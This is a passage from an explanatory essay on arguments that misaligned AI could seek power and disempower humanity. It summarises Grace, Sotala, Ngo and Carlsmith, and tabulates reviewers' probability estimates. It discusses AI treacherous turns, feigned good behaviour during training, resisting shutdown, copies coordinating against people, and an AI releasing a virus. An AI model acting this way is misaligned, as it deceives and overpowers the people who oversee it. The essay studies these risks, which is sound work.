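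A reader replied that a person working with an AI should be compared with two AIs working together. If AI is better than the person, the two AIs do better, and the person is only a "third wheel" who slows them down. That seems right where the person contributes skill. But people also contribute authority, such as the right to sign a contract or command troops, and an AI can't gain that just by being more skilful, because somebody has to grant it.

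Employers may hesitate to give work to an AI because they can't be sure what its goals are. Grace argued that a slightly misaligned AI does the job slightly less well, and that even an AI with perfect goals is worth less to an employer who can't check them. She expected many jobs that require trust to stay with people and their tools unless AI agents were hugely better. Her argument is more convincing for the first years of an AI's use than for later ones. An AI with a long record of good work will look trustworthy, and an AI planning a treacherous turn would have a strong reason to build up such a record.

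### How much better can anyone get?

Grace also asked how much room there is above human performance, which she called headroom. There is none in noughts and crosses, because nobody can beat a competent player. A fork may already have 95% of the value a fork can have, so a superhuman fork designer would achieve little. Other tasks have limits because they are too complex. AI may never predict the weather much further ahead than people can, because small errors in a chaotic system grow quickly.

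She nevertheless guessed that there was a lot of room to improve on human performance overall, most likely where thinking speed limits the work or where people use clumsy methods, as they did for arithmetic before calculators. Carlsmith gave a physical reason to expect this. All human thought, even in large groups, depends on brains that run on about 20 watts, fit inside a skull, and have cells that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Modern processors run about ten million times faster than those cells. A processor cycle accomplishes much less than a thought, so we can't infer from this how much faster an AI would think, but the difference makes it unlikely that human brains are close to a limit.

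Competition is harder to classify. If a brilliant AI prosecutor faces a brilliant AI defence lawyer, trials turn out much as before. But if only one side has AI, even a small advantage can be decisive. A reader of Grace's essay noted that an AI slightly better at business than people could drive most of them out of the market, and that a slightly better tactic can win a war. Jenner and Treutlein similarly argued that a few tasks with plenty of headroom are enough, provided that taking over the world is one of them. They thought AI would become better at that than people would be at defending against it, but gave no detailed argument because they expected most of their readers to agree.

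### Money, allies and rights

Even a large advantage in intelligence may not outweigh other sources of power, such as money, social standing, allies and a reputation for honesty. AI systems might have very little of these. Grace pointed out that they might not be allowed to own property or vote. Most people might treat them with suspicion.

Grace looked for signs that more intelligent beings usually win and found few. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a useful advantage but not domination. Elected politicians are only somewhat smarter than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force. She also noticed that many of the people who become rich and famous through mental ability are writers, actors or comedians, who use it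 to impress an audience, while scientists and engineers, who use it to make choices about the world, become very rich less often.

Grace used chess to answer the objection that people are too similar in intelligence for its effects to show. The gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 points on the standard rating scale, and the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997. So people cover a large part of the scale, at least in chess.

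This is good evidence against treating intelligence as a single force that always wins, but weaker evidence about AI, since no clever person can make a million copies of themselves or work without sleep. Grace's most useful question was whether greater intelligence leads to more control over time. Suppose Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but David has more money and more friends in government. The basic case assumes that Charlotte will eventually have more control than David. Grace knew of no reason to believe this in general. David can use his present advantages to stay ahead, and if Charlotte is an AI, he may own the computers she runs on.

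People may also give up their advantages over an AI, such as money and legal standing, by sharing them. Kaj Sotala, then working for the Foundational Research Institute, listed reasons why people might give an AI autonomy or even put it in charge of a large company. They might face competition, be criminals or terrorists, believe that freeing it was right, be confident that it was safe, or be so close to death that they had little to lose. An AI might also be an adviser in name only. If its advice had never been wrong, Sotala (2018) wrote in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, employees might not dare to ignore it for fear of losing their jobs. Grace herself imagined AIs without any rights persuading people that AIs were an oppressed minority.

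### How much labour would AI supply?

A group of AIs slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while a group as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Grace complained that the basic case leaves open where between these levels the first advanced systems would be. She described a future in which AIs do a tiny fraction of the world's mental work at first, and most of it only after several decades. By then, people would have long experience of dealing with AIs that tried to gain power.

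Recent estimates make the slow part of that future look less likely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates how much agent work the world's AI chips could support. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), that capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure is higher because new chips have improved at running AI models by more than their raw speed suggests. If AI did 1% as much mental work as people and its work grew 4.6-fold each year, it would do 4.6% as much after one year, 21% after two, and 97% after three. This is only an illustration, since growth may not continue at this rate.

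Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents two years' production of hardware could run. They used projected shipments of the fast memory that limits AI chip production to calculate how many chips could be made. They found that these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave an upper bound of nearly two billion. Agents in those numbers could easily work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States, though delays in building data centres might slow their deployment.

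These figures describe capacity, but Grace asked how much AI labour would be goal-directed and highly intelligent, how much would serve the AIs' own goals, and how much of that would go into seeking power. With made-up numbers, if capable agents do half of all AI labour and spend one hour in a thousand on their own goals, only a two-thousandth of the total is available for a takeover. But that share might not stay small. Millions of agents may be copies of a few models, and the copies probably share goals. If they all judged that the time had come to pursue those goals, the share of labour serving them could become very large after years close to zero.

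People also control the hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power had gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. This gives a few companies and governments the means to switch off most of the world's agents. Whether they would do so in time is a political question, and switching them off would get harder as more of the economy came to depend on them. The growth in capacity is a good reason to doubt that AI labour will remain scarce for decades, but we can't infer from it how much power the agents will have, just as we can't infer who governs a country from the size of its workforce.

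### Would the same argument apply to corporations?

Grace's last objection was to the argument as a whole. She rewrote the basic case with "corporation" in place of "AI system", and most of it still worked. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Maximising revenue differs from what people want, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goals. Large corporations can do far more than any individual, and they seek power. This reasoning implies that corporations will take control of the future and ruin it. They do cause real problems, but few people think they will destroy humanity.

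Unlike AI systems, corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, and they may not be intelligent or coherent enough to take over. Grace accepted that these differences might be good answers, but then the argument about AI has to mention them and can't rely only on the claim that something powerful has imperfect goals.

Jenner and Treutlein argued that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because it employs a relatively small number of people, who only partly share its aims and find it hard to coordinate. AI could keep growing in capability where groups of people could not. Carlsmith similarly argued that human abilities limit what corporations can do and human values guide them in important ways, and that neither would be true of a corporation with no people in it.

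Some readers of AI Impacts' list went further and denied that corporations are safe. One cited Exxon, which suppressed its own research on climate change, and the companies that kept selling leaded petrol despite signs that it was dangerous. The reader thought very large corporations might threaten everyone if governments didn't keep them in check. Asked why the same checks wouldn't work on AI, the reader replied that governments already struggle to keep up with the teams of accountants that multinational companies hire to find tax loopholes. An organisation with a vast supply of artificial intelligence, the reader argued, could search for loopholes in every rule that applied to it.

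The comparison is therefore most useful for testing which premises the basic case needs. One is that AI has no human staff who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. Another is that AI grows well beyond the size at which other organisations can still restrain it. Neither follows from intelligence alone. But if Li and Bye are roughly right about the number of agents, a company could soon replace many of the employees who restrain it now, and it might do so just to save money.

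### Does the threshold keep moving?

Jenner and Treutlein thought that most of Grace's objections about power could only delay the problem. Grace had asked whether an AI somewhat more capable than the best person could overpower humanity. Jenner and Treutlein expected developers to keep building more capable systems, so even if the first superhuman AI could not overpower humanity, a later one eventually could. They asked whether people could make the world permanently safe before then, using AI that was still too weak to be dangerous. They suspected that taking over the world would be easier than making sure no later AI ever did.

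A reader accepted that some AI could take over the world of 2022, but pointed out that the world would change too. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a modern force could probably do it with far fewer. That doesn't mean one soldier will eventually be able to conquer the world, because everyone else's weapons have improved too. A soldier who wants power today needs many others to help, and coups often fail because the plotters can't trust one another. The reader concluded that the danger depends heavily on whether AIs would secretly cooperate against people.

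The reply was that such cooperation would become fairly likely at some point, but that people could lose control without it. They might own the entire economy on paper and still find it harder and harder to get what they wanted, as in Christiano's gradual catastrophe. The reader wasn't sure this would be worse than life today, because people already deal with corporations and governments that are cleverer than they are and sometimes get cheated, but are much better off than in the stone age. The response was that institutions pursuing imperfect measures of success may improve life up to a point, then damage it if they pursue those measures much harder. For example, AI might produce advertising persuasive enough to do lasting harm, but other AIs might protect people from it with honest reviews. Nobody in the exchange could say which was more likely.

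The soldier comparison is the best answer to the claim that ever more capable AI must eventually win. It works only if the defenders improve as quickly as the attackers, so it is less reassuring if AI capability jumps suddenly. It also assumes that the AIs people use for defence would side with people.

### Catastrophe without total superiority

All these arguments are about whether AI could defeat humanity outright, but Sotala thought that was too high a bar. An AI could be dangerous without being superhuman at everything, if it had just a few "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation. Even human-level intelligence could be enough for an AI in a powerful position, since anyone with authority over a large nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

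Sotala therefore proposed a lower threshold than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. An AI has a "major strategic advantage" if it can cause a global catastrophe, which he defined as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. An AI might use this advantage even if it expected to lose. If two AIs each want to take over, each would have a better chance if it kept preparing, but waiting gives the other time to move first, so one may act early despite a slim chance of success. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many weak, misaligned AIs reason this way and do enormous damage before people contain them.

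Grace's objections only partly apply to this scenario. A shortage of money and allies would stop many AIs from governing the world, but it might not stop one from releasing a virus. Sotala's scenario doesn't by itself establish the basic case, because ten million deaths would not permanently disempower humanity. But he argued that such a disaster could lead to a worse one by weakening the institutions that would have to deal with the next AI.

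How capable an AI has to be depends on the defences it faces. Bogaart and colleagues described a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, broke into six versions of the web browser Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model found its attacks by studying security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users, so it had to be faster than the updates but did not have to outthink humanity.

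## How was the case rebuilt from first principles?

By 2020 Ngo was dissatisfied with the published arguments that AI might be an existential threat. The early work seemed less relevant now that machine learning dominated AI, and the recent work was brief and scattered. He meant to summarise other people's work, but the summary grew to about 15,000 words and became mostly his own view. It came out in September 2020 as *AGI safety from first principles*. Seven months later Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, finished a longer report that gave a probability for each step of the argument.

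### Ngo's four claims

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo broke the second species argument into four claims. He thought there was a significant chance that all four would come true unless people made a concerted effort to prevent it:

1. People build AIs that are much more intelligent than they are.
2. Those AIs are autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals conflict with ours.
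4. The development of such AIs leads to them gaining control of humanity's future.

He was most confident that people would build such AIs and least confident that the AIs would be agents with large-scale goals, so he gave a new argument for the second claim.

In the agency section of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo distinguished what developers select an AI to do from what the AI itself wants. An AI might trade shares very well and gain power without understanding its effect on society, much as ants build complex societies by instinct. Ngo was more concerned with AIs that deliberately seek power, whether as a means to other goals or for its own sake.

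None of the existing accounts of goals satisfied him. Almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, as Shah had argued. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as if it had goals when that helps to predict what it does, but Ngo pointed out that this works only if you already know which goals are likely. Hubinger and colleagues had required a system to represent its objective explicitly, and Ngo asked what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He described agency instead as six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

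- *Self-awareness.* It understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- *Planning.* It considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism.* It chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- *Scale.* Its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- *Coherence.* All its parts work towards the plan it judges best.
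- *Flexibility.* It adapts the plan when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these abilities. A satnav has a little consequentialism, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. People are less coherent when their goals conflict, and less consequentialist when they refuse to do something regardless of the result. Even an AI with all six abilities might be safe if its goal was to remain subordinate to people.

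### How small tasks could produce large goals

Ngo expected AI to develop agency only if training selected for it, not automatically as it became more intelligent. His evidence included Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard is often easy for AI, and vice versa. Scientific research might therefore be easier to automate than wanting things, which comes naturally to people. He could imagine a language model that answered questions no human could answer but had none of the six abilities.

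But he also saw pressures towards agency. In a complex simulated world, an AI that thinks about the long-term effects of its actions will usually do better, especially against competitors. If several training methods work, companies will probably prefer the one that produces the most agentic AI, because it will be the most useful.

Large-scale goals are harder to explain, since developers can't train an AI on tasks as large and long as the ones they care about. Ngo argued that an AI's goals depend on its concepts, which can apply to new situations. An AI rewarded for gathering resources in a small simulation may learn the general goal of gathering as many as possible, and carry that goal into the real world, where there are far more. Similarly, some people try to influence the world centuries from now, though evolution never selected anyone for that. Developers would also encourage long-term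 goals on purpose, because an AI running a company has to care about results years ahead.

In the comments, Ngo gave a good reason to doubt that this would happen by default. Someone who wants a coffee could slightly improve their chance of getting one by ordering ten. They might order only one to save money, but they might also just be thinking "get a coffee" and not "make sure I have a coffee with maximum probability". Similarly, if Ngo somehow had to bring about world peace to put a cup on a table, he would forget about the cup. He thought an AI told to manage a particular factory might treat its goal in the same limited way, but was "pretty uncertain" whether it would.

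A reader asked whether this assumed that the AI already had common sense, and was therefore already aligned. Ngo replied that common sense is useful for many things, and that an AI trained to follow instructions would need it to do well. His answer makes the paperclip story less likely, but it also weakens his second claim, because an AI that stays within the ordinary meaning of its task has much less reason to seek power.

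Another reader thought Ngo had identified the step that Garfinkel found missing from the classic argument. Garfinkel had complained that people can learn little about which goals developers will produce by counting the possible ones, and Ngo described a process that could produce dangerous goals. Ngo liked the connection but didn't think Garfinkel's objection had inspired him. He had mostly been looking for a better definition of agency.

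### How people could lose control

Ngo didn't think greater intelligence was enough to guarantee a takeover. In the part of *AGI safety from first principles* on control, he doubted that one modern person could take over the stone-age world using only today's knowledge. He described two kinds of disaster. In one, many AIs gradually gain influence within the economy, as in Christiano's scenario. In the other, a single AI makes technological breakthroughs that let it seize control, as in Bostrom's. Four conditions would affect people's chances of preventing either:

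- *Speed.* If a more intelligent AI can design a successor that improves on it by even more, AI research will eventually become much faster. Ngo thought this likely, but the speed-up might not matter much until AI was already superintelligent. In that case, the period just after human-level AI could still be slow.
- *Transparency.* If people could see an AI planning to betray them, they could shut it down first. Researchers can read and change every connection in a neural network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. But AI designs may change so quickly that what researchers learn soon becomes obsolete.
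- *Constrained deployment.* Developers could run AIs on secure computers and allow them only a few approved actions. Ngo thought it more plausible that competition would put an AGI assistant on almost everyone's phone.
- *Coordination.* Governments have not cooperated well enough to stop global warming, and the danger from AI is harder to model. Ngo thought they would find it easier to agree if AI passed human level over decades and weaker systems misbehaved visibly.

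He wanted people to stay in control until AIs were much better than people at safety research, and to make sure those AIs were aligned. He didn't expect people to have to control every future AI themselves.

One reader objected to the division between "us" and "the AIs", arguing that people would enlist AIs against other people, give them more resources, and remove safeguards for fear that a rival would do so first. This is a good objection to the second species picture, because a government might trust its own AI more than it trusts another government. But this behavior makes the danger greater, since people would hand over power before any AI had to take it.

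### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith assessed the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He chose that date because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether he was right. He was concerned with APS systems, which have three properties:

- *Advanced capability.* They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, political strategy, hacking or persuasion.
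- *Agentic planning.* They use a model of the world to make plans for achieving objectives, and then carry out those plans.
- *Strategic awareness.* Their model of the world is good enough to show what they could do with more power over people and their surroundings.

The Go program AlphaGo has objectives and makes plans, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't an agentic planner unless it produces the plan to achieve an objective of its own.

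The table gives the probability Carlsmith assigned to each premise, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The last column multiplies the probabilities together.

| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
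| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways when people use them than to build ones that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
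| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. The 40% for premise 5 is the chance that AI will disempower humanity, given that misaligned AI has already done as much damage as about six Hurricane Katrinas.

A reader can replace any of the numbers, as Carlsmith encouraged people to do with his forecast of AI progress. Someone who was certain of the first two premises and accepted the other four numbers would get nearly 10%. Carlsmith had little confidence in the exact figures. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

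### The reasoning behind the middle premises

*Incentives to build APS systems.* Carlsmith expected people to want APS systems mainly because planning is useful for work such as running a company or a scientific experiment. He also counted cases where nobody wants the planning itself. If flammable tables are the cheapest to make, manufacturers have an incentive to make them, even if customers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, training a general planner and then adapting it might be the cheapest way for developers to automate many tasks.

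His main doubt was whether these tasks required planning. He thought people had often been wrong when they predicted that AI would need human abilities to do human tasks. Self-driving cars, for example, manage without much understanding of the wider world.

Carlsmith used an example from Garfinkel to test Drexler's alternative of dividing the work among many services. One system predicts how a plan would affect a company's earnings, another proposes plans, a third predicts whether human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of them individually has the objective of raising the company's earnings, but together they plan towards it with strategic awareness, so the combination is an APS system. Using separate services avoids the premise only if people do enough of the work to control the result, or if the services don't function together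 as a planner.

*The difficulty of alignment.* An AI that controls an electrical grid might send power only to town A during storms, though its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. This misalignment could do serious harm, but Carlsmith worried most about the kind that would lead the AI to hack into other computers to improve its calculations, or to resist attempts to take it off the grid.

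He expected a faulty objective to give an AI reasons to do such things when power was easy to get. Most people don't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This is a reasonable answer to Gallow's point about billionaires, though it makes the danger depend on how easily an AI can gain power.

He also gave examples of how selection can produce the wrong objectives. In one experiment, simulated creatures evolved in a world where trees hid them from predators. They became so attached to trees that those past reproductive age would starve rather than leave.

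Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build an APS system that would not seek power in unintended ways under any physically possible conditions. But developers only need it to behave in the conditions it will actually meet, and they can control its abilities, opportunities and incentives as well as its objectives. An employer doesn't need a contractor to share all the company's goals, because the contractor has no access to the company's bank account and the law discourages theft. These precautions might fail if the contractor were a brilliant hacker. Carlsmith was unsure how well such precautions would work with AI, so he gave this premise a probability of only 40%.

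Carlsmith accepted Garfinkel's point that nobody will sell many house-cleaning robots that kill cats. He was more worried that people would decide to use dangerous systems that pass every test and are extremely useful. He imagined scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than people and rewarding them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections and make their users rich, but would seize power if that got them more food. When a pandemic begins, the pressure to use them becomes very strong, and anyone who refuses may lose to a competitor who doesn't.

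A company that uses a dangerous AI may receive most of the profit while the rest of the world bears most of the risk. The more companies and governments can build such systems, the more likely it is that one of them will be careless. But carelessness can be expensive. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes cost the company about $20 billion directly and more in cancelled orders. Drug companies also compete fiercely without abandoning safety, perhaps because of regulation and the threat of lawsuits. Carlsmith put the probability of large-scale harm at 65% because he had already assumed that dangerous systems were useful and easier to build than safe ones.

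The case for catastrophe also assumes that people would fail to correct the problem. An AI that seeks power may not get much of it. It might need money, human workers and many computers, and a factory that makes advanced chips costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. Those trying to stop it would also have other AI systems to help them. People have limited dangerous or objectionable technologies before, including human cloning.

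Climate change is still getting worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s. Like Soares, Carlsmith thought developers might respond to warnings about AI by fixing only a system's visible behaviour. An AI could also behave well for years after people started using it, then seek power once other failures had weakened society. He put the chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to the complete loss of human power at 40%, because he thought people might still recover.

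### How the new arguments differ from the old one

| Step in the classic argument | *AGI safety from first principles* | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| People build superhuman AI | Kept | AI needs to beat the best people only at some tasks that bring power |
| It arrives by a sudden jump | Not required, but speed affects control | Not required, but speed leaves less time for correction |
| It is one goal-directed agent | One or many agents, with six abilities in different degrees | One or many planners, which people have incentives to build |
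| Its goals are wrong | Training gives it unwanted goals by default | Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones |
| Wrong goals lead it to seek power | This requires large-scale goals, unless it wants power for its own sake | People use systems that seek power and do great damage |
| It is strong enough to win | This depends on speed, transparency, deployment and coordination | People fail to correct the problem |
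| The outcome is catastrophic | People lose control of the future | Permanent loss of power is very likely to be a catastrophe |

Both arguments keep the central idea that capable agents with the wrong goals could take control from people. But neither requires a sudden jump, which answers the doubts that Garfinkel and Adamczewski had raised. Carlsmith pointed out that people use "take-off" to mean several different things: progress that is fast, breaks with earlier trends, leaves one group far ahead, feeds on itself, or comes from one system improving itself. These can happen separately, and he assumed none of them.

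Neither argument requires a single dominant system. This partly answers Drexler, though a collection of services would have to act as an agent to be dangerous in the way Carlsmith described. Shah's objection to utility functions has less force against these arguments, because they define agency by what a system does when it thinks and plans.

Carlsmith's largest additions concern what people do. In a footnote he quoted Garfinkel's hope that developers wouldn't "plough ahead", and he answered it with separate premises about why people would build the systems, why they would use them, and why they might fail to correct the damage. Competition between developers matters in all three. In the paperclip story, by contrast, the factory owner makes one foolish decision and has no chance to correct it.

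### Stronger, or only less specific?

Ngo's and Carlsmith's arguments don't require a sudden jump, so people can't dismiss them just because they think one is unlikely. But without the jump, Carlsmith has to explain why people would fail to fix their mistakes despite having time. His comparisons with climate change and superintelligent chimpanzees show how that could happen, but not that it is likely, so his probabilities for these steps are mostly personal judgements.

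Lowering the standard for dangerous AI involves a similar tradeoff. Carlsmith acknowledged that his definition of advanced capability includes systems that might not threaten humanity even in large numbers. This makes it more likely that APS systems will exist by 2070, but less likely that they would disempower everyone. A reader who accepts the first premise because it covers fairly weak systems should judge the fifth with those systems in mind, rather than an all-powerful superintelligence.

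In other ways, Carlsmith's argument is more specific than the old one. It has a date, a threshold for damage and a probability for every step, so critics can identify exactly where they disagree. Ngo claimed only a "significant chance" and gave no date. Ngo's account of agency is more detailed than Carlsmith's, but it doesn't predict how strongly any particular kind of training will develop the six abilities.

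In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo conceded that he might have relied too much on comparisons with people in discussing AI goals. People conquered the world through intelligence and a relentless drive to survive and thrive, and an AI might lack that drive. But he argued that nobody knows how to reason about generally intelligent systems without such comparisons, since human history is the main reason to expect intelligence to matter so much. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but it doesn't make the second claim more likely to be true.

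Shah raised a different problem with Carlsmith, who acknowledged it in the report. Carlsmith had tried to define planning and strategic awareness so that a system with bad objectives could be expected to seek power whenever power would help. Fewer real systems may meet definitions strong enough to support that prediction, and the prediction may not follow from definitions weak enough to cover most useful AI agents. Someone could easily use the weak meaning when judging whether people will build APS systems and the strong meaning when judging what those systems will do. Carlsmith considered this one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead people.

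Philosophers have since divided the argument in other ways. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduced it to two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. They then asked how humanity might survive if either premise were false. Thorstad and Tarsney focused on the step from an AI's goals to its pursuit of power.

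## Which premise did reviewers find weakest?

Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, chose reviewers for a draft of his report and sent them a questionnaire asking for their own probability for each premise. In December 2021, Carlsmith published ten of the replies in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He later added two more, from the forecaster Eli Lifland in 2022 and the philosopher Ben Levinstein in 2023.

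Garfinkel, Kokotajlo, Soares and Neel Nanda worked on AI safety or governance. Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad and David Wallace were philosophers who worked mainly on other subjects. Leopold Aschenbrenner described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate". A software engineer and a computer scientist stayed anonymous, and an economist sent a review but didn't want it published.

The table gives the reviewers' answers as percentages, each conditional on the earlier premises being true. "Timelines" is the chance that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070, and "high-impact failures" is the chance that such systems will do more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power.

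| Reviewer | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
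| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Soares | 85 | – | – | – | – | – | over 77 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | under 0.001 |
| *Median of ten* | 65 | 80 | 57.5 | 64 | 57 | 90 | 2.75 |
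| *Carlsmith* | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |

The medians leave out the computer scientist, who mostly gave upper or lower limits, and Soares, who merged the six premises into three in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. In the same comments, Soares called 5% "much too low". The median for catastrophe covers nine reviewers because Wallace gave no number.

Reviewers gave disempowerment and alignment difficulty the lowest median probabilities, at 57% and 57.5%. Their estimates for these two premises also had the widest ranges in proportion, from 0.5% to 95% for disempowerment and from 0.1% to 80% for alignment difficulty. But both results depend heavily on Thorstad's answers. Without them, the medians for timelines, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures are all 65%, the median for disempowerment is 64%, and the widest ranges are for timelines and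 high-impact failures.

The reviewers didn't agree on which premise was weakest. Three of the ten gave their lowest probability to alignment difficulty, two to timelines, two to high-impact failures, two to disempowerment, and one, Nanda, to incentives. None gave their lowest probability to catastrophe.

### Two reviewers a hundredfold apart

Multiplying Kokotajlo's six numbers gives about 43.5%, and multiplying Garfinkel's gives about 0.4%. The first total is about 108 times the second, and dividing Kokotajlo's number for each premise by Garfinkel's shows where the difference comes from:

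108 ≈ 2.6 (timelines) × 1.1 (incentives) × 5 (alignment difficulty) × 1.8 (high-impact failures) × 3.2 (disempowerment) × 1.3 (catastrophe)

The two reviewers' disagreement about alignment difficulty contributes most to the gap between their totals, but the totals would still have differed by a factor of more than 20 even if the reviewers had agreed on this premise. Kokotajlo thought that APS systems would probably exist by about 2030, that alignment was likely to be hard, and that people might easily get no suitable warning shot. His overall estimate was 65%, higher than the product of his probabilities for the individual premises, partly because he distrusted multiplying them.

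Wallace's total of 2% understates how dangerous he thought APS systems would be. It is low mainly because he gave only a 10% chance that such systems would be possible by 2070. If they are possible, his other numbers imply about a 17% chance that AI will disempower humanity, compared with 8% for Carlsmith's. Wallace's 10% now looks much too low, since by 2026 AI models were already working as agents on long tasks.

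### Would misaligned AI seek power?

In his answers to Open Philanthropy's questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel named alignment difficulty as his most important disagreement with Carlsmith. He accepted that most goals one could write down for a planner would lead it to seek power in harmful ways, but he didn't accept that a real system with somewhat faulty goals would probably do so.

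Garfinkel imagined a toy car that can start its engine or leave it off. Starting the engine lets the car move at many different speeds, so nearly every possible goal favours starting it. But if people give the car negative feedback whenever the engine starts, it will quickly learn to leave the engine off. Adding thousands of possible speeds makes the engine far more useful without making the training harder.

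In another example, people train a system to avoid violence and to stay away from the one door marked "FIRE EXIT". It then moves to a new building, where it remains peaceful but walks through a fire exit, because it had learned to avoid only the original door. The system is misaligned but does not seek power. Carlsmith found the example useful. He thought goals about achieving results might be more closely connected to power than rules about what not to do, and said he needed to be clearer about this.

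Garfinkel also doubted that faulty feedback could turn a personal assistant into a world conqueror. He argued that training changes behaviour gradually, so intermediate versions would make clumsy attempts at conquest, and people would have to keep rewarding those versions. Carlsmith was more worried that people would reward good behaviour from a system that was behaving well only to gain power later. This is a strong reply if the system can plan. Garfinkel had some sympathy with it, and thought such a system might work through its failed attempts in an internal simulation that nobody could read.

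Garfinkel and Carlsmith disagreed about how to picture an APS system. Garfinkel pointed out that a couch potato, who plans the day and understands what power is, seems to meet two parts of the definition. He argued that describing the couch potato as a set of objectives makes this harmless behaviour seem very hard to produce, like keeping an object still with thousands of powerful rockets strapped to it. Carlsmith replied that even a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and that a superintelligent one might find many kinds of power just as easy to get. But he admitted that brilliant scientists can be quite like couch potatoes in other ways.

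In his last comparison, Garfinkel said it was an open question whether AI that kills everyone is more like a crashing plane or exploding trousers. Planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it. Anyone could make trousers explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers produces an explosion by accident. Carlsmith liked the example, and said that if power-seeking was not a natural failure for APS systems, "things are really looking up".

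Wallace suspected that people would need to understand an AI's goals to build an APS system, much as Garfinkel had argued that goals and ability develop together. He also doubted that anyone would use a method as crude as training data to teach AI its goals. Developers have since relied heavily on training data, so this doubt is a weaker reason for optimism than it was in 2021.

Thorstad gave alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1%. In his review he asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and a clearer account of planning and strategic awareness. His 2026 paper discusses a game-playing agent that learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad argues that a system trained on text from almost every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make this kind of mistake, and that many of the known examples involve very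 simple systems. These arguments support a lower probability, but hardly one as low as 0.1%.

One commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* said they had "guffawed" at Thorstad's total. Another replied that extreme probabilities are not wrong in principle, since anyone who considers millions of possibilities has to give most of them a tiny probability, but also found some of the numbers in the table "pretty ridiculous".

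### Would people stop it?

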